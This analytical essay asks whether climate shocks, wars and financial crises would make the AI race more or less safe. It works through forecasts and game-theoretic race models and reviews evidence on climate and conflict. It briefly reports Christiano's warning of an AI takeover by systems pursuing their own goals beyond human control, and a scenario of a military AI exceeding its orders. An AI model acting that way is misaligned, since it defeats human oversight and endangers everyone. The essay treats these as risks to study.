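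Rescuing the financial system might be enough to revive investment in AI. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, told the Bulletin that Washington would probably have the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, inject huge amounts of cash, as it did after 2008. The same article cites Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, who thinks record government debt and a weaker dollar leave less room for a rescue. Xinhua reported in mid-November 2026, as AI shares were falling, that traders were almost certain the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates in December. A rise would make borrowing for data centres more expensive.

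If a government did rescue an AI company, the effect on safety would depend partly on the terms. Ramzanali says any relief should bring public benefits in return, such as a government shareholding. Officials could use a shareholding to demand more testing, but it would also give them a financial reason to want the company to grow.

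## The case that instability changes little

There are two main reasons to doubt that outside events will have a large effect on AI. The causal links between a drought or a recession and an AI laboratory may be too weak to matter much, and many of the expected shocks may arrive after the race is over. Both the hope that a crash will slow AI and the fear that a war will speed it up assume that such events have a large effect.

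### Kwa's objections

Thomas Kwa spent about four hours on Ren's argument before commenting on *Should longtermists focus more on climate resilience*. He examined one route, in which climate change leads to extremism and instability, these lead to autonomous weapons, and the weapons lead to an AI catastrophe. He called each link reasonable but had doubts about all three.

Kwa argued that scarcity need not cause war, because fighting harms both sides and they can still make a deal over whatever is left. He quoted the economist Chris Blattman, who doubts that water shortages are a persistent cause of war, because many shortages have not led to one. Blattman thought the evidence linking climate to conflict was a little stronger, though clearer for violence between individuals than for wars that last years. Ren and another reader both considered this link well established. That other reader argued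 that a shortage can break a fragile peace even if nobody becomes less rational.

On the second link, Kwa pointed out that the United States has used Predator drones since 1995, through several rises and falls in extremism, simply because they work. He thought investment in autonomous weapons depended more on their share of military budgets than on how militarised the world was. The drone example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a weapon that is always useful can still sell faster when buyers are more afraid.

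The third link was Ren's claim that the greatest danger would be a military AI that misread an order to kill an enemy population and went further than its makers intended. Kwa replied that nobody knew how to steer a sufficiently advanced AI towards any goal, and that companies already had enough economic reasons to build AI that pursues goals. Ren conceded that a military AI misreading such an order was probably not the greatest danger.

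Kwa's commercial point has become much stronger since 2022. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July, five months after the Gulf war began.

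Technical progress also sped up during the war year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, guessed that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without the war, so these figures don't rule out an effect, but they make it hard to believe that the war slowed the leading companies much.

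### The arithmetic of a chain

Kwa also quantified his doubt. If someone is 70 percent confident about the direction of each of three independent steps, the chance that all three go as expected is 0.7³, or about 34 percent.

The chance that the chain ends where Ren expected is higher, because two reversed steps cancel out. Suppose that hardship made countries fight less, and that fighting slowed work on autonomous weapons. Hardship would then still lead to more of these weapons, though for reasons Ren didn't have in mind. Exactly two steps can reverse in three ways, each with a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063, so the chance that the net effect has the expected direction is

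0.343 + 3 × 0.063 = 0.532.

That is barely better than a coin toss, and the average effect is smaller than that probability implies. If each step counts as +1 when it goes as expected and −1 when it reverses, so that all effects have the same size, the average for one step is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Averages of independent steps multiply, so the average for the chain is 0.4³ = 0.064, or 6.4 percent of what the effect would be if every step were certain.

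This result assumes that each failed step works in reverse, but a failed step may instead have no effect. Most of Kwa's objections suggest no effect, since he doubts that scarcity causes war but does not claim that it prevents war. If each step has a 30 percent chance of doing nothing, the average effect is 34.3 percent of the full one, more than five times as large as when failed steps work in reverse.

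It also depends on the steps being independent, meaning that knowing how one turned out wouldn't help predict the others. That is doubtful here, because weak institutions could make a country more likely both to fight over a shortage and to deploy weapons recklessly. Suppose institutions are brittle in half of possible futures, where each step has a 90 percent chance of going as expected, and resilient in the other half, where the chance is 50 percent. Each step still has a 70 percent chance overall, but the average effect rises to 25.6 percent.

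| Assumption | All three steps as expected | Net effect in the expected direction | Average effect, as a share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, failed steps reverse | 34.3% | 53.2% | 6.4% |
| Independent steps, failed steps do nothing | 34.3% | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| Brittle or resilient institutions, failed steps reverse | 42.7% | 62.8% | 25.6% |
| All steps succeed or reverse together | 70% | 70% | 40% |

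The 70 percent figure was only Kwa's illustration. But the table shows that someone can find every step in a chain plausible and still have little idea of the final outcome.

### Ren's network

Ren agreed that Kwa's route was unlikely on its own and called the links after the first "absolutely tenuous", since societies have rarely been under so much stress. He replied with the network argument, in which no single route has to produce the whole effect. Kwa's objections mainly concerned the arms race in military AI, but *Systemic Cascading Risks* also includes mistrust that blocks an agreement on AI and tension that makes nuclear and biological weapons more dangerous.

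Parallel routes can add up to a large effect. Ten routes that each deliver 6.4 percent of a full effect would together deliver 64 percent. But adding routes does much less to make the direction of the overall effect predictable. If nine independent routes of equal strength each have a 53.2 percent chance of making matters worse, the chance that most of them do so is only about 58 percent.

Ren's routes also aren't independent, because many of them share a first step. If scarcity doesn't cause conflict, every route that depends on conflict fails. Routes that don't involve conflict would still be possible, such as inflation helping to elect an extreme government in a rich country.

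A network can also absorb a shock. Ren wrote that the damage depends on how resilient the affected systems are, and a country with full grain stores and a solvent government may suffer little from a bad harvest. This is sensible, but nobody in the exchange had measured that resilience. A commenter who works on climate for Founders Pledge told Ren that he was making very strong claims from fairly limited evidence, and warned that citing the climate literature selectively can justify almost any conclusion. Ren softened his wording in response.

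By the end, Kwa's and Ren's views were closer than they first seemed. Ren had abandoned his tenfold estimate, and Kwa thought several people should work on political stability, with at least one of them considering the climate.

### Forecasts of when AI will be decisive

The argument from timing is that, even if the links are real, most of the damage will come too late to affect the AI race. *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks*, a preprint addressed to climate scientists, warns that dangers from AI may appear sooner than many effects of climate change. Ren's own projections for water shortages, migration and rising seas are for 2050. He expected both the new technologies and the political crises to develop over the 10 to 30 years after 2022, but the technologies may not take that long.

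The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gives some of the later dates. In April and May 2026 it asked its panel about an AI system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their economically useful non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert gives a 25 percent chance of it by 2039 and a 50 percent chance by 2050, while the median superforecaster's 50 percent date is 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives an overall chance of roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050, so the race could easily last through the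 decades of climate damage that worry Ren.

Paul Christiano expects a decision much sooner. He helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the start of his November lectures in Toronto, where he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world and no human could stop them. In a podcast interview that month (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers don't slow down.

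The gap between these forecasts is enormous, and the fact that they concern different events only partly explains it. A takeover would presumably require very capable AI, but not AI that is affordable in every office job. Lifland and colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project are closer to Christiano's forecast. They expect an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

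Recent progress supports the earlier dates. The institute's experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could already complete tasks of 3.1 hours. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By his account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

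There are reasons for caution, though. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far, and the institute's milestone is closer to those questions than to mathematics. The short forecasts also share a source, METR. Its estimate was the largest single influence on Lifland and colleagues, and Christiano cites METR too, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

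Forecasters' moods also change. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what humans can. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, but in 2025 only Todd had done so. The institute's median dates are probably too late, but it would be rash to plan only for the next three years.

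### Which shocks could come in time

For a stressor to matter in a short race, it has to arrive quickly and its effects have to reach AI developers quickly.

War can do both, most obviously by cutting off chips from Taiwan. But a war between great powers is unlikely in any three-year period. The forecaster poppinfresh estimates a 35 percent chance of one by 2100. Spreading that risk evenly over the years from 2022 gives less than a 2 percent chance in the next three years and about a 12 percent chance by 2050. Tension over AI could make the near-term risk higher. Smaller wars are much more common, and the Gulf war has already begun.

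A financial crisis can also start within days, as the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 showed, but it may affect AI slowly because companies have already paid for so much compute. A crash in 2027 might therefore have most of its effect on AI in 2028 and 2029. That would be soon enough to matter on Christiano's three-year horizon, but too late if superintelligence arrives within a year.

Simultaneous harvest failures are the climate shock most likely to come in time to affect the AI race. One of Ren's readers described floods and droughts on several continents that suddenly cut food production by about 10 percent. One bad growing season would be enough, and prices would react within months. *Systemic Cascading Risks* reports that world cereal prices rose 27.3 percent in a year during the pandemic. In Tunisia, high food prices contributed to a wave of protests, and the president suspended democratic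 rule. But Tunisia doesn't build frontier AI. A food crisis would have to turn major powers against each other or distract their leaders to affect the race much.

The slower stressors would mostly not affect a short AI race. The sea will not rise far by 2029, and most of the migration that Ren expected by 2050 will not have happened. *An entire category of risks is undervalued by EA* warns that climate pressure could bring extreme governments to power in rich countries, but the United States will hold only one presidential election in the next three years. Even the risk of harvest failure depends mainly on warming that has already happened, so larger grain reserves might protect a short race from a food crisis, but cutting emissions today would do almost nothing.

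The shocks that do occur also matter more in a short race. A six-month disruption is a sixth of a three-year race but only a fortieth of a 20-year one. Christiano told Patel that if a laboratory delayed a very powerful system for safety reasons, there was a good chance that someone would steal it or the techniques to build it. He estimated that fixing security might take six to 12 months. If a war or diplomatic crisis broke out during those months, laboratories might find it much harder to slow down.

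The early forecasts also cannot show that shocks change little, because they assume that nothing delays AI progress. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), an earlier AI Futures Project forecast, explains that its dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government intervention to slow it down. The forecasters had previously implied that they allowed for such delays, but admitted they hadn't thought much about them. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause and governments then to reach an international agreement. If this or another long delay extended the race into the 2040s, slower stressors such as the droughts and migrations Ren discusses would matter again.

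Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that politics, geopolitics and the economy increasingly determine how AI develops. She bases this partly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is now one of the AI Futures forecasters. Its technical predictions held up well, but most of its political and geopolitical ones didn't. A forecaster's good record of predicting what AI can do is therefore little reason to trust their judgment about which wars or recessions are safe to ignore.

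## What a shock changes in a simple model of the race

A crisis can make rivals more hostile while slowing one of them down. Game theory helps to work out the net effect on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model is very simple, but it shows which quantities a shock would have to change to affect safety, and most later work builds on it.

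### The rules of the model

Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could build the AI without precautions. It chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar trade-off between speed and safety for AI companies.

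A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much less the team values a rival's success than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model measures capability and safety on the same scale. One unit of capability is the speed a developer would give up for complete safety. If complete safety took 20 months and the leader were four months ahead, the lead would be 0.2 units. Nobody knows how long complete safety would take, so we can't convert the American lead over China into these units.

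### Two teams that know each other's capabilities

Suppose the leader has chosen some level of safety s. To overtake, the follower has to make up the whole lead by cutting precautions, so it must choose a safety level just below s minus the lead. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about s − lead. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). Overtaking pays when

s − lead > s × (1 − e),

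which simplifies to s > lead / e. A leader that goes above this level gives the follower a reason to overtake, and a leader that goes below it takes a risk for nothing. So the leader chooses

s = lead / enmity,

or complete safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

The teams could get there in small steps. Suppose the lead is 0.2, the enmity is 0.4 and the leader starts at complete safety. The follower can win with a safety level just under 0.8, which is better for it than the 0.6 it would get by losing. The leader then lowers its own safety level slightly to get back in front, the follower lowers its level again, and so on until the leader reaches 0.5. At that point winning and losing are both worth 0.3 to the follower, so it stops.

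### A crisis in numbers

In this example the race has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster. If a crisis doubles enmity to 0.8, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent, although neither team's capability has changed. If the crisis also hurts the follower more than the leader and doubles the lead to 0.4, safety returns to 0.5. If it hurts the leader more and halves the lead to 0.1, safety falls to 0.125. As long as safety is incomplete, a shock improves it only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does.

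How much a rise in enmity matters also depends on the lead at the start:

| Lead | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.4 | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 95% | 97.5% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

A leader that is barely ahead is already reckless, and one that is far ahead can ignore its rival's fear. Shocks could therefore change little in a very close race or a very unequal one, but they matter more in the cases in between.

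The model gives little reason to expect a slump to improve safety. If a recession lowers both teams' capabilities by the same amount, the lead and the level of safety stay the same. If it halves both capabilities, say from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.3, the lead halves and safety falls. Extra time doesn't help, because teams in the model don't learn anything while they wait. A loss of funding for safety research would do clear harm. If complete safety took 40 months instead of 20, a four-month lead would count as only 0.1, and the leader would take half as much care.

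### More teams and more information

When everyone knows everyone's capabilities, only the top two teams matter, but adding teams tends to bring those two closer together. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't even know that. They draw each capability at random between zero and an upper limit, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. With an upper limit of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

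| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance reduces the risk because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race. But knowing everything can be safer than knowing only one's own capability. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and an upper limit of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 60 percent when teams know everything and 73 percent when they know only their own capabilities. Adding teams can also slightly reduce the risk when capabilities are private and the upper limit is high, because a weak and desperate team is then less likely to win.

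### Luck

In the original model the highest score always wins, so two equally capable teams that know they are equal abandon all precautions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes this result less extreme by adding luck. Its "decisiveness" parameter, m, measures how much small advantages matter. When m is very large, the formula for the leader's safety becomes lead divided by enmity, as in the original model.

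For two equal teams that know each other's capabilities, the model gives a safety level of 2 / (m × e), capped at 1, where e is enmity. With m at 10, doubling enmity from 0.4 to 0.8 cuts safety from 0.5 to 0.25. With m at 5, it cuts safety from 1 to 0.5. Luck therefore makes a tied race much less dangerous, but a rise in enmity can still halve safety.

Luck also changes the effect of secrecy. In one set of simulations with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when m was below 6, and more dangerous above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without offering proof, and the US Air Force privately feared that the United States was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four, compared with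 its own 40. Reliable information might have prevented that race. But the launch of Sputnik showed everyone that the two countries were close, and the space race followed. A few chosen cases can't test the theory, but they suggest that the secrecy a crisis brings could make a race either safer or more dangerous.

Enmity has two sources in the same model. States may already be rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing the race would be dangerous whoever won. A border clash would increase the rivalry. A distant war in which AI weapons proved decisive could make losing look more dangerous, even if relations between the competitors stayed the same.

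Emery-Xu and colleagues also let governments differ in how much they mind a disaster. They suggest that autocracies may mind less, and find that in their model a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocracy of this kind than against another democracy. A crisis that brought a less accountable government to power in one country could therefore lead both countries to take fewer precautions.

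### A follower that gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows why a larger lead might not be good news, although the worked example treats it as such. In the paper's model, each side gains knowledge by chance over time, and in every period it can either wait or deploy the technology. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, and any given version becomes less dangerous as its builder learns more.

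More enmity never reduces the risk in this model, but a larger lead can either reduce or increase it. If enmity is high and the follower's inferior technology has a decent chance of winning, the follower gambles on it before understanding it properly. A tied race would be less dangerous because the follower could get the same performance more safely. A follower that is hopelessly behind gives up. In the example, a crisis that doubled both enmity and the lead might therefore not bring safety back to 0.5. That would depend on whether the crisis hurt the follower too badly for it to gamble.

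Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also reacted to what their opponents had just done. In one such game, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, but unsafe moves add to the chance that the company loses everything at the end. Unlike an AI disaster, this loss doesn't hurt the other player, so the game can't show how people would behave if an unsafe move endangered everyone.

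Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both sides always deploy their most advanced version if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the follower can wait, and above 20 percent both sides can hold back until one catches up or masters the technology. An emergency safety programme that cut the chance of disaster per attempt from 21 to 16 percent could therefore raise the total risk by leading both sides to deploy.

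A shock that changes the size of the lead could also affect diplomacy. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a deal in which the leader shares other discoveries if the follower gives up a dangerous technology. When the rewards for winning are high, the deal works only if the gap between leader and follower is in a middle range. A crisis could move the gap into or out of that range.

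### Patience, safety research and the number of labs

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each speed up or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and the danger begins when the more capable company gets ahead of it. The companies race if the danger is low, but racing non-stop is no longer an equilibrium if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, they may either race or keep pace with safety knowledge. Both would prefer to keep pace, but each will do so only if it expects the other to slow down too. A crisis could therefore start a race at these levels just by changing what each company expects of the other.

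Slower safety research makes restraint harder. In the simplest version, the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, and restraint is possible only if that hazard is at least (1 − g) × (α − β). Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of development, α is how fast a company's own progress raises its profit, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers it. If α − β is 1, the hazard is 0.6 and g is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 and restraint is possible. If a funding crisis then cuts g to 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.7, above the hazard, and restraint is no longer possible. Impatience can have the same effect, and so can secrecy, because a company that hides its best models can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

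This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safest, but the teams in their model have no agreement to protect. Rivals that have agreed to slow down need to see whether the other side is cheating, so closing a channel between governments would probably do more harm after such an agreement than before one.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives rough numbers for a race between AI labs. He assumes that three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. With two labs, the transition takes 27.7 months and the risk is 53 percent. With four, it takes 14.6 months and the risk is 81 percent. Because the starting figures are assumed, the differences between these cases are more informative than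 the exact numbers.

On these figures, a crash that bankrupted one of three labs would help a lot. But Gan assumes that each lab's compute stays the same, so the model leaves out the possibility that the survivors buy the failed lab's chips and use them to go faster.

Higher interest rates would matter less than the loss of a competitor. Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, his measure of accumulated danger, before a lab accepts it. With three labs, the required reduction is about 8.25 percentage points, of which 7.5 come from the contest for commercial leadership. Doubling the annual discount rate from 3 to 6 percent would raise the total only to 9, while removing one lab would lower it to 5.

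Researchers disagree about whether fear of catastrophe encourages restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that greater danger favours restraint, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, a costlier catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which players deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it. Part of this result may be a matter of definition, since a costlier catastrophe means that players expect to lose from more deployments. But staying out of the race does offer little protection if a rival's AI could destroy you anyway.

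*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the bleakest result, that competition drives safety down to the minimum. It defines a country's security as its own capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. The result follows almost directly from this formula, which includes the harm from falling behind but not the harm from a disaster.

### The price of compute

An energy or chip shock makes compute more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. When the price rises for everyone, the competitors buy less for both purposes. Less safety research makes a disaster more likely, but weaker systems are also easier to make safe.

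Whether a cut in compute makes disaster more or less likely depends on how much harder safety becomes as systems improve. Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute used for them, and that all competitors halve the compute they use for both. If each 1 percent gain in performance reduces safety by about 2 percent, each competitor's odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41 percent. If it reduces safety by only 0.5 percent, the odds fall by 16 percent. The break-even point is 1 percent, and nobody knows whether the true figure for AI is higher or lower.

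A price change that affects only one competitor works differently because it gives one side a cost advantage. Jensen and colleagues find that a moderate advantage can make the race more dangerous, while a huge one makes it safe because the other side can no longer compete. They checked these results by computer for many values but did not prove them in general. If the results hold for AI, an energy shock that made electricity somewhat more expensive in China than in the United States could be worse for safety than one that shut most Chinese developers out of the race.

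### Which quantity each shock moves

| Shock | Quantity it moves | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontation between the competitors | Enmity rises | Falls, unless the lead is large |
| Distant war that shows the military value of AI | Enmity rises because losing looks worse | Falls |
| Loss of chips or power that mainly hits the leader | Lead shrinks | Usually falls, but may rise if the follower was about to gamble |
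| Loss of chips or power that mainly hits the follower | Lead grows | Rises, unless the follower gambles |
| Higher energy or chip prices for everyone | Price of compute rises | Could rise or fall |
| Crash that bankrupts some labs | Number of teams falls | Usually rises |
| Fall in donations to safety groups | Safety research slows | Usually falls |
| Higher interest rates or leaders afraid of losing power | Patience falls | Falls, perhaps only a little |
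| Closed diplomatic channels | Information falls | Could rise or fall, but falls if it breaks an agreement |
| Rise of a less accountable government | Disaster matters less to one side | Falls |

Drought isn't in the table because it doesn't change any of these quantities directly. It would first have to cause one of the other shocks, for instance by cutting hydroelectric power or starting a confrontation. Pessimists expect a crisis to bring fear, short horizons and lost channels for negotiation, and each of these has its own row. The hope that AI will solve the crisis is harder to place. It would make success, even a rival's, worth more to everyone, and so might lower enmity.

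### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues fix each team's capability before the race starts, so a government can't respond to a scare by doubling its budget. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep this assumption because they argue that such races are usually too short for budgets to grow much. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn allow resources to vary in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). In their model, giving each company more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the market. If this is right, evidence that a crisis increased AI spending wouldn't be enough to show that the crisis made AI more dangerous.

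The original model also has no regulator. Gan estimates that a common rule able to slow all three labs by up to 12 months would cut the risk from 75 to 47 percent. Making every lab use 25 percent of its compute for safety instead of 5 percent would cut the risk less than one might expect, to 53.6 percent, because the labs would also put more compute into capability research and finish sooner. Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

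The model leaves out domestic politics because each team acts as a single person with one level of enmity. In reality, a president may fear China more than the head of an AI company does, but the company mostly decides how much testing to do.

The model's most important omission may be time, since the teams choose their safety level only once. Suppose a crisis doubles both enmity and the lead, and after a year enmity returns to 0.4 while the follower is still rebuilding. The formula gives a safety level of 0.5 during the crisis and 1 afterwards. If the follower instead recovers while enmity is still high, safety falls to 0.25.

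## Whether environmental stress causes conflict

A drought can affect the AI race only indirectly, through its other effects, and the one pessimists mention most often is violence. Ren considered the link between climate and conflict well established, but Kwa was less sure. Researchers have had much the same argument since about 2007. Most now accept that heat and drought make group conflict somewhat more likely in some places, but they still disagree about the size of the effect, and estimates of it have been falling.

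Group conflict ranges from riots to civil war, and studies measure different parts of that range, so evidence that heat causes riots does not show that it causes civil wars. *The Impact of Climate Change on Conflict* (Koubi, 2025) uses the common thresholds of 25 battle deaths for a civil conflict and 1,000 for a civil war.

### Comparing a place with itself

If a hot district has ten violent clashes in a typical year and a cool one has two, heat may not be the reason. The hot district may have worse land laws or bitter memories of an earlier war, and researchers can't adjust for causes they haven't measured. In 2010, conflict researcher Halvard Buhaug compared average rates of civil war across African countries, including South Africa and Nigeria. In *Climate and Conflict*, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) draw no causal conclusions from such comparisons because the countries differ in too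 many ways besides climate.

The three economists rely on studies that compare each place with itself over time. If the hot district has ten clashes in an ordinary year and 11 in an unusually hot one, its land laws and memories can't explain the difference, because they were the same in both years. A typical study follows many places for many years and estimates

conflict = β × climate + place effect + year effect + error.

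The place effect accounts for whatever makes one place more violent than others every year, and the year effect accounts for whatever makes a particular year more violent everywhere. The coefficient β then measures the link between a place's unusual weather and its unusual violence.

Even if heat clearly affects conflict, that doesn't make it the whole cause of any particular conflict. Burke and colleagues compare heat's effect to that of rain on car accidents. Drivers' mistakes and mechanical faults cause nearly all crashes, but a mistake is more likely to end in a crash on a wet road.

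Comparing a society with its earlier self works best for short events, because a society changes little from one year to the next. Over a century, it may change so much that the comparison means little. Studies of hot years are therefore an uncertain guide to the effects of slow warming, which gives people time to adapt but may also wear them down.

Weather can also change when a conflict happens without changing the total amount of violence. If clashes rise by 10 percent in a hot year and fall by 10 percent in the next, the heat has only brought them forward. Burke and colleagues check for this by adding together the effects of the current and previous years' weather. The timing could still matter in a short AI race, because a war brought forward from 2032 to 2028 might happen during the race instead of after it.

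The year effect keeps β from measuring the effects of worldwide shocks, a gap that matters more for AI. If harvests fail on several continents and food prices jump everywhere, the year effect absorbs any resulting rise in violence shared by all countries. These studies are therefore poor evidence on whether a worldwide food shock like the one Ren described would cause conflict.

### Early estimates and their critics

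In 2013 Hsiang, Burke and Miguel pooled 60 studies and reported that group conflict rose by 14 percent for each standard deviation of change toward warmer temperatures or more extreme rainfall. The standard deviation measures how much a place's climate usually varies. In a place where it is half a degree Celsius, a year half a degree warmer than average would bring 14 percent more conflict. Koubi mistakenly gives the result as 14 percent per degree, which would halve the effect in that place.

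Their 2015 review of 55 studies put the figure for temperature at 11.3 percent. Some studies of cold periods in history find that abrupt cooling also led to conflict, and too much rain can be as harmful as too little. Burke and colleagues think the relationship between temperature and conflict is U-shaped, with most modern societies on the warm side, where further heat increases the risk.

Buhaug and co-authors objected in 2014 to how the economists had chosen and combined studies. The literature ranges from land invasions in Brazil to civil wars in Africa, and an average across such different events may describe none of them. For example, if heat increased riots by 20 percent and had no effect on civil wars, the average of 10 percent would be wrong about both. When Buhaug and his co-authors corrected some of the problems they saw, the results became "mixed and inconclusive". The economists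 replied the same year in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses*. Their 2015 review partly meets the objection, because it estimates how much the effect varies between studies as well as its average.

Researchers may also report the version of their analysis that gives the most striking result. *Natural Resources and Conflict*, a separate review that pools many studies, finds that the choice of measures and statistical models greatly affects whether a study finds a significant link. For the 2015 review, Burke and colleagues obtained the data behind 24 studies and ran the same standard analysis on each, and the teams behind five others ran it for them. This limits the bias from choices made within a paper, but it can't account for studies that found nothing and never appeared in a journal.

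In 2018 Adams and co-authors criticised researchers for mostly studying countries already at war, because looking only at wars leaves out the droughts that passed peacefully. Comparing the same place at different times solves only part of this problem. It can show that drought makes a violent country more violent, but the result may not hold for a peaceful one.

### Smaller effects from more studies

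The same three economists and a fourth, Ferguson, updated their work in 2024 in *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, this time with 80 studies. They again found that extreme climate raises the risk of group conflict, but the average effects were smaller. In *Climate change and conflict*, a summary for general readers, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel project that the average change in climate expected by 2050 will increase group conflict by 4.9 to 9.8 percent.

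*Does climate change cause conflict*, a post from the International Growth Centre (a development research organisation), explains where this range comes from. According to the post, a moderate worsening of the climate increases group violence by about 2.5 percent, and many regions face two to four times that much warming. If "moderate" means one standard deviation, as in the earlier reviews, the estimated effect of warming has fallen by more than three-quarters since 2015. The economists call the new estimates "somewhat smaller", which would understate a fall that large. Such falls are common in young fields, where striking results are often published first.

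The projection may also be too high, because it leaves out any new ways of adapting that people find before 2050. It uses the response to a few bad years to predict the effect of decades of warming, which the IGC post calls a big leap.

### What a few percent means

A relative increase sounds larger than it is when the starting risk is low. Suppose a fragile country has a 5 percent chance each year of a new civil conflict. A 9.8 percent increase would raise that chance to 5.49 percent (5 × 1.098), not 14.8 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates and for a stable country with a yearly risk of one in 1,000.

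| Change in climate | Relative increase | Yearly risk, fragile country | Yearly risk, stable country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Moderate worsening, 2024 estimate | 2.5% | 5.13% | 0.1025% |
| Change expected by 2050, low | 4.9% | 5.25% | 0.1049% |
| Change expected by 2050, high | 9.8% | 5.49% | 0.1098% |
| One standard deviation of warming, 2015 estimate | 11.3% | 5.57% | 0.1113% |

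Under the high projection for 2050, the fragile country's chance of at least one outbreak over ten years would rise from 40.1 to 43.1 percent. That difference would be too small to notice in one country, but twenty such countries would together have one more outbreak about every ten years.

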